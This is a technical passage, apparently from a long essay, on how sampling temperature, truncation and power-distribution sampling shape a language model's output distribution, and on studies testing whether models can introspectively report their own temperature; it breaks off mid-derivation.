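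Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove, in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, that the two distributions can be almost completely different after only two tokens. In one example of their construction, the first token is either *a*, with probability 1/11, followed by one certain continuation, or *b*, with probability 10/11, followed by any of 10,000 equally likely continuations. At T = 0.5, the sampler picks *b* about 99 per cent of the time, whereas *a* has a probability of about 99 per cent under the power distribution with α = 2. The total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, is therefore 0.98.

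To sample from the power distribution one token at a time, a sampler would need more than the logits. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the correct next-token probability is proportional to

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}\;\zeta_t(v), \qquad \zeta_t(v) = \sum_{\text{continuations } w} p(w \mid x, y_{<t}, v)^{\alpha}$$

The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second, ζ, is a sum over every possible continuation after token *v*. In the second arrangement above, ζ is 1 for A and 0.514 for D, and multiplying by these values brings X back from 0.31 to 0.46. Nothing follows the last token, so the correction disappears there and the two methods agree.

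Because that sum is too large to compute, Karan and Du approximate it with a sampler that writes a draft, then repeatedly picks a random position, redraws everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the probabilities of the two complete drafts. Others have since built faster samplers. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 competition mathematics problems and found that it scored 66.8 per cent when it generated one answer and 79.2 per cent with a faster sampler using sixteen candidates. The network was the same in both cases, so a report of how often it answers correctly would have to account for the sampler's method as well as its numerical settings.

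Sharpening whole outputs can also cause the reversal in the X and Y example. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied self-consistency, a method that generates several solutions and takes the most common answer. They describe cases in which three moderately likely solutions reach the correct answer while the single most likely solution reaches a wrong one. The correct answer wins the vote under ordinary sampling, but the wrong answer can win when each solution's probability is raised to the fourth power. In their tests, this sharpening lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They sharpened with the power distribution, so these drops don't measure the effect of temperature.

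### When reasoning comes before the answer

Arzhantsev and colleagues split each output of a reasoning model into a chain of working, *c*, and an answer, *a*. With the settings written in, the answer distribution becomes

$$m_s(a \mid x) = \sum_{c} P_s(c \mid x)\; P_s(a \mid x, c)$$

Each chain leads to its own probabilities for the final answers, and the answer distribution is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each chain occurs. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read these probabilities directly from the model. After one chain on a four-choice science question, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct assigned the options probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. Another chain on the same question could lead to different probabilities.

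The settings affect both factors in each term of the sum. Suppose the answer is either X or Y, and the first token of the reasoning chooses between two methods. The network picks method 1 with probability 0.7, and method 1 leads to X with probability 0.6. It picks method 2 with probability 0.3, and method 2 leads to X with probability 0.1. At T = 1, the total probability of X is 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45, so Y is more likely. At T = 0.5, the probability of method 1 rises to 0.84, and the probability that it leads to X rises to 0.69. The probability that method 2 leads to X falls to about 0.01. The total probability of X is now 0.59, so X is more likely. Squaring and rescaling the original 0.45 would give 0.40, which wrongly predicts that X becomes less likely.

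How much the probabilities vary between chains also matters. Huang and colleagues distinguish two extremes with the same average. In the first, every chain leads to the same probabilities, say 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. In the second, 60 per cent of chains lead to X with probability 1, and the rest lead to Y with probability 1. In the first case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of X to 0.69 in the final draw. In the second, temperature has no effect on the final draw and can change the result only by changing which chains occur.

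The second extreme makes self-report especially difficult. Once a chain has ended in certainty about X, the network's logits put nearly all the probability on X, even though 40 per cent of chains would have ended in Y. Those probabilities are conditional on the chain the model wrote. A user who then asks how often the model would give the same answer wants an average over chains it did not write.

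Sharpening whole chains of reasoning even slightly can change which ones occur. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) applies one exponent to the reasoning and another to the answers. With Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, raising the reasoning exponent from 1 to 1.005 increased the average share of correct candidates from 66.48 to 71.77 per cent. An exponent so close to 1 would barely affect a single token. But the log-probabilities of two long chains can differ by hundreds, and with a difference of 200, an exponent of 1.005 multiplies the odds of the likelier chain over the other by e^(0.005 × 200), or about 2.7. The best final accuracy, however, came from sharpening only the answers.

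### What the network would have to compute

Suppose an operator wrote the true temperature, k, p and order of steps into the prompt. Together with the logits, these settings would determine the probability of each one-token answer. For a longer answer, the network would also need the logits at each step of every continuation the sampler might produce. It would have to apply the settings at each step, multiply the probabilities along each continuation, identify the answer each continuation states, and add up the probabilities for each answer. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10⁵³ ten-token continuations, and one pass through the network gives logits only for the next token.

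A model doesn't always need to enumerate every continuation to know its answer distribution. Nearly all of these continuations have negligible probability, and on an easy question almost all the likely ones end in the same answer. A model asked for the capital of France can be confident about its answer distribution at any ordinary temperature. On harder questions, a network might have learned to estimate its answer frequencies from the prompt without following each continuation. Only experiments can show how accurate such estimates are in trained models.

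Such a shortcut would have to take the settings into account, and no single correction works for every question. In the table above, the same fall in temperature raises X in one arrangement and lowers it in the other, although both start from 0.40. Yang and colleagues found that one fixed exponent changed the distribution mildly for some problems and nearly collapsed it onto a few solutions for others, because the spread of probabilities among complete solutions differs from problem to problem. So even a network with access to T and to stored answer frequencies for T = 1 would need further information about the paths that produce those frequencies.

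An outside observer can avoid all this by running the model many times and counting the answers, since the counts include the effect of the operator's settings. This takes many runs when the leading answers are close in probability. For four answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a formula that Huang and colleagues use implies that an observer who sees only the final answers needs about 420 runs to identify the most common one with a 5 per cent risk of error. The figure is approximate because the formula is exact only for very small risks. The network can't count answers this way during a single reply, because it has the text of only one run.

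## Whether a model has an output distribution of its own

A network that gives "red" a probability of 0.7 at T = 1 will answer "red" every time under greedy decoding. Suppose an operator runs it greedily and a user asks how likely the model was to say "red". One can defend 0.7, because the unmodified distribution belongs to the model and the operator overrode it. One can also defend 1, because the network and the sampler produced the answer together and could not have produced any other. Or one can say that the model has only logits, and that no probability exists until somebody chooses the settings. A person who doesn't know the settings could also average over the possible ones, which gives 0.85 if T = 1 and greedy decoding are equally likely.

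All four answers use the same arithmetic for the sampler. The first three differ on which part of the system "the model" refers to, while the fourth, averaging, is a way to handle missing information.

### Reading beliefs off answer frequencies

Keeling and Street give the most developed argument about which settings count, although they ask about beliefs rather than outputs. Researchers often attribute credences, or degrees of confidence in propositions, to language models. One method is to ask a model the same question many times. If 95 of 100 replies to "Who directed Fight Club?" name David Fincher, the researcher infers a confidence of around 95 per cent. But that frequency depends partly on the temperature, which the user chooses. If the model has a credence at all, it is presumably encoded in the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. The user's choice comes from outside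 the network and changes the frequencies without changing the weights. Keeling and Street conclude that the frequencies cannot reliably indicate a credence.

Temperature can greatly distort a measure of a model's confidence. In a temperature sweep reported in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), agreement among a model's repeated answers fell from 66 per cent at T = 0.2 to 30 per cent at T = 2. A researcher who measured confidence by agreement would conclude that it had more than halved. The confidence the model stated in words stayed near 50 per cent throughout, and the model's accuracy stayed at about 37 per cent up to roughly T = 1.6. The stated confidence was no more trustworthy than agreement, because the model was overconfident at every temperature.

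Keeling and Street then consider the reply that the temperature used in training, typically T = 1, may be non-arbitrary. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to correct the model's predictions, which are the probabilities at that temperature. The same reasoning favours top-p with p = 1, which discards no tokens and draws each one with the probability the network learned. The objection that frequencies are distorted does not apply to those collected under these settings.

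They accept this repair but point out that it only removes an objection. It gives no positive reason to think that the frequencies track a credence, even when nothing distorts them. Reading the probabilities directly from the network doesn't supply one either, because probabilities attach to tokens and credences attach to propositions, so some principle has to connect the two. Keeling and Street try three:

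- The probability of "Yes" could be the credence, but this leaves out "sure" and "absolutely".
- The sum over all affirmative tokens includes those, but the affirmative and negative totals then fall short of 1, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle".
- Dividing by the combined total for yes and no removes the irrelevant tokens, but it also removes "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the proposition.

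There is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

Most of these difficulties apply to beliefs, not to the output distribution. A network can have a definite probability of producing "Yes" without believing anything. The only part of the argument that also applies to outputs is the claim that the training temperature is not arbitrary.

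Other researchers use the unmodified distribution in a similar role. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) treats it as a measure of the model's "intrinsic hesitation". Temperature still affects this measure indirectly, because it influences the text the network conditions on at each step. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares sampled choices with a "model belief" computed from token probabilities. In a simulated study of demand for Pampers, the two had nearly identical averages at T = 1 over 1,000 runs. Sampling theory predicts this match, because frequencies at T = 1 converge on the unmodified probabilities. The match therefore doesn't show that those probabilities are beliefs.

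### Why training singles out a temperature

A short derivation shows why the training temperature matters. In next-token training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a text. It adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true token. Suppose that after some text, token *i* comes next with frequency *r*ᵢ, and that training uses a temperature *T*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ in the softmax. The loss and its slope with respect to each logit are

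$$L = -\sum_i r_i \ln q_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{q_i - r_i}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

The slope is zero only when *q*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ for every token. The logits must then equal *T*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ ln *r*ᵢ, plus any constant. If an operator later samples at another temperature, the probabilities are

$$q_i \propto r_i^{\,T_{\text{train}}/T_{\text{deploy}}}$$

The output distribution depends on the two temperatures only through their ratio. When they are equal, the sampler reproduces the frequencies the network learned, whatever that temperature is.

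A temperature of 1 therefore has no significance in itself. A network trained at T = 1 on the frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the train example learns the logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. If trained at T = 2, it would learn 3.58, 2.20 and 0, and sampling it at T = 2 would give the same results as sampling the first network at T = 1. A developer could turn the first network into the second without any further training by doubling the output of its final layer. The converted network's distribution at T = 1 would then be 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The distribution at the training temperature is the one with a claim to be the model's own, and the distribution at T = 1 has that claim only because developers typically train at that temperature.

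The derivation assumes that the network matches the frequencies in its training text perfectly, which real networks only approximate, and that matching them is the right standard. One alternative is to choose the temperature at which a model's probabilities best match how often it is right. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) did this for Google's Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-choice questions about latitude, and the best temperature was 3.3. An answer with a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 would have a probability of only 0.66 at that temperature. But the best temperature can differ between sets of questions, so this standard is a weaker basis for calling one distribution the model's own.

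### Temperatures in reinforcement learning

Most models that people talk to have also gone through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network and a sampler generate complete responses, a scoring method rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The sampling temperature for these responses is a design choice and need not be 1.

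The first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 responses per question at T = 1. Other projects used different temperatures. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared 0.6 with 1.2 early in training and found that training at 1.2 started with lower rewards but was more stable and eventually overtook training at 0.6.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared sampling temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0 during reinforcement learning. At 0.6 the network explored too little, and at 1.0 its early rewards were 3 to 4 per cent worse than at 0.85. The paper's rule of thumb is to choose the temperature that keeps the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, at around 0.3. The developer therefore adapts the temperature to the logits, whereas in next-token training the logits adapt to a given temperature.

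The network then has two training temperatures, one from next-token prediction and another from reinforcement learning. *TGRL* (2026) samples one group of responses at temperature 0.3 and another at 1.2 within the same training run, so "the value used in training" is not a single number for such a model.

The choice matters because the ratio argument can also apply to reinforcement learning. If the training program samples responses at some temperature and adjusts probabilities computed at that temperature, the model shows the trained behaviour when the operator samples at the same temperature. The table shows the calculated probability of "red" for a network whose training made it 0.7 at the training temperature.

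| Training temperature | Deployed at 0.6 | Deployed at 1 | Deployed at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Some training methods mix temperatures less visibly. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that responses sampled at temperature T follow the network's original distribution only when T = 1. Suppose a developer samples responses at T = 0.5 and then trains the network to imitate them at T = 1. "Red" appears in 84.5 per cent of those responses, so a network that imitated them perfectly would learn 0.845 as its new unmodified probability. By the same calculation, a second round would raise it to 0.97. The effect of a setting outside the network is now part of its weights, which blurs Keeling and Street's distinction between exogenous and endogenous factors.

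This kind of training is common. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the makers of DeepSeek-R1 trained the model on about 800,000 examples, which they produced largely by sampling from a partly trained version and filtering the results.

An undocumented training temperature would be hard to work out from a model's responses. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) trained models at fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and calculated the temperature at which each response would have been most likely. Most of these estimates were well below the actual temperature for training at 1.5 and well above it for training at 0.9.

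### Rewards and the scale of the logits

Reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean even when it uses T = 1. Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward applies to individual responses, not to a distribution. The average reward is highest when the best response has all the probability. As that response's probability approaches 1, the log-odds between it and any other response grow without limit, so the reward alone doesn't fix a scale for the logits, whereas text frequencies do.

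Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the network. In the textbook form of this penalty, the best achievable log-odds between responses A and B are

$$\ln\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = \ln\frac{\pi^{\text{ref}}_A}{\pi^{\text{ref}}_B} + \frac{R_A - R_B}{\beta}$$

where π is the trained distribution, π^ref belongs to the earlier version, *R* is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. This does fix a scale, but the scale depends on β. *DeepSeek-R1* used a coefficient of 0.001. With that value, a reward difference of 1 would add 1,000 to the log-odds at the optimum, which amounts to certainty. Training stops long before this point, so the final scale depends partly on when the developer stops. The DeepSeek team also replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, which further loosened the connection to next-token training.

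Measurements show that training sharpens the probabilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On one set of mathematics problems at T = 0.6, the original had an entropy of 0.47 and the trained version 0.22. The trained version reached 0.47 at T = 0.9. If training had multiplied every logit by 1.5, the original at T = 0.6 and the trained version at T = 0.9 would have identical output distributions, but equal entropy doesn't show that they do.

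Post-training can also change the ranking of tokens, as well as the scale. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random and examined the probabilities of the first token. The base version of OLMo-3 7B, trained only on next-token prediction, assigned a probability of 13.6 per cent to 4 and 13.2 per cent to 3. The post-trained version assigned only 4 per cent to 4 and 69 per cent to 3. Temperature never changes the ranking, so no temperature could recover the base model's distribution from the post-trained one.

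A model's recommended sampling temperature may differ from the temperature used in training. Gu and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models at the recommended temperature of 0.6, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training of the larger Qwen3 models as mirroring that of DeepSeek-R1, which suggests but does not establish that they too were trained at T = 1. If so, users are advised not to sample from the distribution at the training temperature, and the recommended temperature raises a probability of 0.7 to 0.80 before any truncation. Google, by contrast, recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3.

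The case for calling the unmodified distribution the model's own is therefore strongest for a base model trained at T = 1, because training scaled its logits to match the frequencies in the text. A post-trained model still has a definite distribution at T = 1, but there is less reason to treat that distribution as the model's own, because later training may have used other temperatures and pursued a goal other than matching frequencies.

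### What the probabilities describe

Wagner and Abend distinguish three tasks that a language model could perform, using a case like a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model that continues ordinary text should output "heads" as often as writers do, which may be more than 60 per cent of the time if people tend to mention heads first. A model asked to guess the next toss should always output "heads", because that guess is most likely to be right. A model asked for the probability of heads should output "60 per cent". Only this last reply describes the coin, and it does so in the text itself rather than through the probability of a token.

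The prompt can change a model's task even if the weights stay the same. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should give "are" a probability that matches its frequency in similar text. If the prompt is instead a question about which word is most likely to follow, a model that answers perfectly would say "are" every time, provided "are" is the most frequent continuation. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers who expect the same probabilities in both cases are confusing estimation with prediction.

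Decoding can change the task too. Wagner and Abend describe a predictor as a decision function applied to a learned distribution. Always taking the most probable answer is one such function, and it makes the fewest errors if the learned distribution is perfect. An operator has reason to sample at T = 1 for varied stories and to decode greedily for correct answers. Both choices use the same distribution for different purposes, so neither distorts the model.

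This adds to Keeling and Street's doubt about frequencies. If training rewards the best answer, a model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer should still give it every time, even at T = 1. Models are often overconfident in published tests, which fits this account, as Wagner and Abend note, but would also fit a model that misjudges its accuracy. Their argument concerns what ideal training would produce, and actual models fall somewhere between the three tasks. The argument counts against treating the unmodified distribution as the model's opinion, but not against treating it as a fact about the model's outputs.

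### Counting the sampler as part of the model

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) computes a language model's policy by dividing its logits by the temperature and taking the softmax, so changing the temperature changes the policy. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly treats temperature as part of the model, in a test prompt that describes sampling temperature as one of the model's parameters. These conventions fit the idea that the model is the whole system that produces the text, but they are not arguments for it.

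The main advantage of this view is that anyone can check a claim about the distribution by running the system many times and counting the outputs. That distribution also reflects logit bias, grammar constraints and everything else that affects what users receive. Users may never receive samples from the unmodified distribution, for instance when a provider fixes top-p below 1, as Google appears to do for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

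The difficulty is deciding where the system ends. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent needs a boundary between it and its surroundings and an identity that lasts from one use to the next, and that language model agents do not easily meet either condition. If the temperature is part of the agent, a developer who changes it halfway through a conversation has replaced one agent with another, even though the weights and the earlier text are the same.

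Anyone who counts the sampler as part of the model needs a reason to leave out other programs that affect the final answer, such as one that picks an answer by vote. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models solve different hard problems at different temperatures, and it proposes voting among answers sampled at several temperatures. The distribution of the final answer then depends on the voting rule as well as the temperatures.

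A network without access to its sampling settings lacks knowledge about the model itself if the sampler counts as part of the model. If the model is only the network, the settings are a fact about its surroundings, like the name of the company that runs the server.

This affects how to score a test of self-knowledge. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, define one kind of introspection as the ability to compute properties of one's own policy accurately. Their definition says that the network's parameters govern the policy and that the model samples actions from it, but does not specify a temperature or truncation. Under greedy decoding, a forecast of 0.7 for "red" would be perfect if the policy is the unmodified distribution, and 30 percentage points too low if the policy includes the sampler. (Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection in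 the first place.)

### Attributing only the logits

One could avoid choosing a boundary or a temperature by saying that the model has no single output distribution. The network produces logits for any text, and these correspond to a family of distributions, one for each combination of settings. On this view, a question about the probability of "red" is incomplete unless it includes the settings, as in "What is the probability of 'red' at T = 0.5 with nothing discarded?"

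This position fits the limits on what the logits determine. A property that holds at every temperature, such as the ranking of the tokens, can belong to the model without anyone choosing a temperature. The position also treats all deployments equally, which suits open-weight models.

The weakness is that training gives the scale of the logits a meaning. For example, of two base models trained at T = 1, one might learn that "late" is twice as likely as "full", and the other that it is four times as likely. If all of the second model's logits are exactly double the first's, the second model at T = 2 produces the same distribution as the first at T = 1. Without reference to the training temperature, the two models then have the same family of distributions, even though they learned different things about the text. Recovering that difference requires the training temperature, which restores part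 of the case for treating the unmodified distribution as the model's own.

Someone who denies that any one distribution is the model's own could reply that the training temperature is a fact about the model's history, which helps interpret the logits but doesn't settle the question. This reply is more convincing for post-trained models, which may have been trained at several temperatures. For a base model, it sets aside the fact that best explains why the logits have the values they do.

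### Averaging over possible settings

A model that cannot see its settings could forecast its own output by averaging over them, with more weight on the settings it considers more likely. In the example from the start of this section, the logits give "red" a probability of 0.7, and T = 1 and greedy decoding are equally likely:

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.85$$

If each deployment receives half of all requests, "red" will appear in about 85 per cent of replies, so the forecast is right on average, but it is off by 15 percentage points in each deployment. A sampler would need a temperature of about 0.49 to produce "red" with a probability of 0.85, and neither deployment uses that temperature.

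Despite this, 0.85 is the best single forecast. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting "red" as 1 and any other answer as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.85 has an expected score of 0.1275 across the two deployments, while 0.7 and 1 both score 0.15. Someone who knew the settings and forecast 0.7 or 1 as appropriate would score 0.105, so not knowing them raises the expected score by at least 0.0225.

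The average works less well for repeated answers. Suppose a user sends the same prompt ten times in separate conversations to the same deployment. Treating each reply as an independent draw with a 0.85 probability of red gives a 20 per cent chance of ten reds. The true chance is 51 per cent, because greedy decoding guarantees ten reds and T = 1 produces them about 3 per cent of the time. A better forecast would keep the two possibilities separate, with even odds that the probability of red is 0.7 or 1. A single "blue" would then rule out greedy decoding and lower the forecast to 0.7.

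The model also has to average the resulting distributions, not the temperatures. In the earlier example, where token A leads to answer X and two other tokens lead to Y, X has a probability of 0.40 at T = 1 and 1 under greedy decoding, which average to 0.70. Sampling at T = 0.5, halfway between the two temperatures, gives X a probability of only 0.46.

A model might base the weights on common settings it learned from developer documentation in its training data, or on some evidence from the text it has already produced. A developer could also train it to forecast its own replies, using replies collected under many unlabelled settings. By the cross-entropy argument above, the forecasts would move towards the average for that mixture of settings, so they would be wrong on average wherever operators used a different mixture.

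Averaging assumes that each deployment has a definite distribution and gives a forecast for someone who doesn't know which deployment they are dealing with. It therefore doesn't compete with the other three positions about what the model's distribution is. If a provider fixes the settings and the model knows them, one deployment gets all the weight, and the average equals the distribution of the network and sampler together. If those settings are also T = 1 with nothing discarded, the unmodified distribution gives the same number.

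## Experiments that ask models to report their temperature

A model that could work out its own temperature would not need to average over possible settings. Temperature affects which words the sampler draws, so a model could try to infer it by reading what it has just written. Two studies from 2025 tested this on commercial models and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they used different criteria for whether a model knows its temperature.

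### Elephants at two temperatures

For *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan queried Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 in late 2024. They chose it over the newer Gemini Pro 1.5 because its output varied more across the temperature range of 0 to 2. They used 0.5 as the low temperature and 1.5 as the high one.

Simply asking the model to estimate its sampling temperature rarely worked. It usually replied that it had no such setting, and it sometimes confused sampling temperature with body temperature. Comșa and Shanahan then told it that it was a language model with a sampling temperature, and asked whether the value was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model answered "relatively low" because its recent responses had been consistent and accurate, although it had apparently written nothing before that reply. At 1.5, it denied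 having the parameter and began writing broken sentences without giving an estimate.

A third prompt had the model write a short sentence about elephants, then a short paragraph on whether the temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finally the single word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and ended with LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains, commented on the unconventional imagery, and ended with HIGH.

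The method also failed at times. Of ten more high-temperature replies in the appendix, two end in LOW. In one, the model wrote a plain sentence about the grassland habits of mountain elephants and judged it short and simple. In the other, the reflection degenerated into a long run of disconnected words, a very clear sign of high temperature, but the last word was still LOW. Comșa and Shanahan picked the ten replies to show how much the output varied and left measuring accuracy to others, so eight out of ten is not an accuracy rate.

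Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process connects that state to the report. In the elephant test, the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons about that style to reach its verdict. They contrast this with another test, in which Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not have done. It had most likely imitated human accounts of writing, so no causal process connected the report to how it wrote the poem. Imitation is a less plausible explanation for a correct report of temperature, because people have no sampling temperature to describe and the operator picks the value for each request, after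 training has finished.

They use "internal" to mean, broadly, hidden from the user. Temperature is internal in that sense even though it lies outside the network. So the definition gives the result they want only if the sampler counts as part of the model.

### Factual and crazy sentences

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, suspected that the model was only judging how creative its sentence was, which would produce correct answers as long as only temperature affected creativity. So they repeated the elephant test, asking for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*). Google had withdrawn the original Gemini models by then, so they tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each of the nine prompts three times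 at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, or 567 requests per model.

All four models nearly always reported HIGH after a request for a crazy sentence and LOW after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. The subject mattered less, though three of the four models reported HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

A second experiment compared self-reports with outside judgements. Song and colleagues showed all four models the sentences that any of them had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, told them the kind of sentence requested, and asked whether the temperature was high or low. Neither the self-reports nor the outside judgements were more accurate than chance, and models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

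The effect of the prompt's wording is strong evidence that models do not reliably report their temperature. A model running at T = 0 that reports HIGH because someone asked for a crazy sentence is not tracking its temperature. The chance-level accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because it largely follows from the same effect. The second experiment covered six low temperatures and six high ones, so a model that always answers HIGH after "crazy" and LOW after "factual" is right exactly half the time on those sentences. Even if it judged the remaining third, the neutral sentences, correctly 70 per cent of the time, its overall accuracy would be only 57 per cent.

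The comparison between self-reports and outside judgements was also uneven. The judges ran at T = 0, while the sampler drew each self-report at the temperature under test, so at 1.5 or above it could easily pick a verdict to which the network gave a lower probability. But the self-reporting model had an advantage too, because it had already written a paragraph of reflection that it could use as further evidence, whereas the judges saw only the sentence. In the first experiment, Song and colleagues also excluded replies without a valid verdict. This may have removed some of the most garbled high-temperature text, for which the right answer would have been most obvious.

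An informal test gave a more favourable result. Lovre, a user of the forum LessWrong, had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write 200 stories at random temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 and then guess the temperature of each one. The guesses had a correlation of 0.62 with the true temperatures. When two stories had different temperatures, GPT-4 gave the higher guess to the one written at the higher temperature 73 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent if the temperatures differed by more than 0.3 (counting ties as half right). Lovre avoided lower temperatures because the stories all resembled the one at T = 0, and higher ones because the text quickly became incoherent.

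These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues. A story contains more evidence than a sentence, and all of Lovre's stories came from the same request, so style did not vary independently of temperature. Ranking two stories also doesn't require a fixed boundary between high and low temperature, whereas the words "crazy" and "factual" could push a model's answer across such a boundary. But the test doesn't show that GPT-4 had more information about its stories than another reader would have had. Lovre planned a comparison with human guesses but never ran it.

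Nobody seems to have published a replication on models from 2026. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) still relies on the two 2025 studies for its discussion of temperature. The outside judges performed at chance, so the data don't support the paper's claim that an outside model can infer the temperature from the prompt and the text. A replication would now be difficult on many leading commercial models because developers can no longer set the temperature, but they still can on open-weight models.

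### What counts as introspection

Song and colleagues use a thermometer example to object to the lightweight definition. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and a causal chain leads from their body through the thermometer to the answer. The lightweight definition would count this as introspection, although the person has only read an instrument that anyone else in the room could have read.

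Comșa and Shanahan have a partial answer. Their definition follows theories in which introspection is inference from one's own behaviour, so that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. Comșa and Shanahan also require the report to depend on the model's internal activity while it produces the report, which arguably excludes a thermometer held by someone else. A closer comparison might be a person who notices that their speech is slurred and concludes that they are drunk.

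Song and colleagues could reply that anyone else reading the output can also see signs of its temperature. For them, introspection would be useful because it could tell people things about a model that an outside evaluator couldn't find out as easily, and a report based only on the visible text doesn't do this. They therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives privileged access, meaning that it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than an outsider with no special knowledge could with the same amount of computation or less.

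The two sides also differ on hidden reasoning. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a reasoning model could write and assess a sample sentence in an inner monologue, so the user would see only the final report. Song and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because a third party could prompt the model for a sentence and assess it the same way.

How hard their definition is to meet depends on what the third party has. Someone with only the text lacks the logits, but someone who also has a copy of the network can recover them all, apart from small numerical differences, by running it once over the finished text. The network never receives the temperature as input, so the model has no evidence about it beyond the text and the logits. No model could therefore estimate its temperature more accurately than the best estimate available to an observer who has both. At most, it could make the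 estimate with less additional computation, because it already computed the logits while writing. Whether that would satisfy the definition depends on whether the computation used for writing counts.

Aoki and colleagues define a stricter version, under which the model can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot. They count the sampling process among these internal states. This is misleading for temperature, because the sampler uses the value without passing it to the network.

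Temperature is therefore an unusual test of introspection, because the setting is absent from the network. A model's failure to report it is weak evidence about whether the model can report states that are present in the network. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a later paper by two members of Song's team, credits Jack Lindsey with demonstrating privileged access in an experiment that altered a network's internal activity. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access as mixed.

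Other researchers have added conditions. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the lightweight definition to one of several criteria, "grounding", which requires a report to depend causally on the state it describes. Another criterion, "internality" (explained in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, 2026), excludes cases such as the elephant test, in which a model infers something about its internal state from text it has already produced.

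Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is not enough to show introspection. They also want evidence that the model represents its internal state as its own, rather than merely responding to it. For example, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the network's internal values passed a threshold. Its reports might be reliable, but the rule would not be introspecting.

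### What the text could reveal

None of these experiments measured how much information about the temperature the text contained, though a reader who knows the logits can calculate this. Mikhaylovskiy derives the most likely temperature of a text by comparing the logits of the sampled tokens with the logits expected at each temperature. In the train example, the logit of the sampled token averages 1.62 at T = 0.5, 1.40 at T = 1 and 1.21 at T = 2, so a reader who saw an average of 1.62 over many similar positions would estimate a temperature of 0.5.

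The same calculation works when every position has different logits. It is simplest to estimate the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. The most likely value, and its approximate standard error, satisfy

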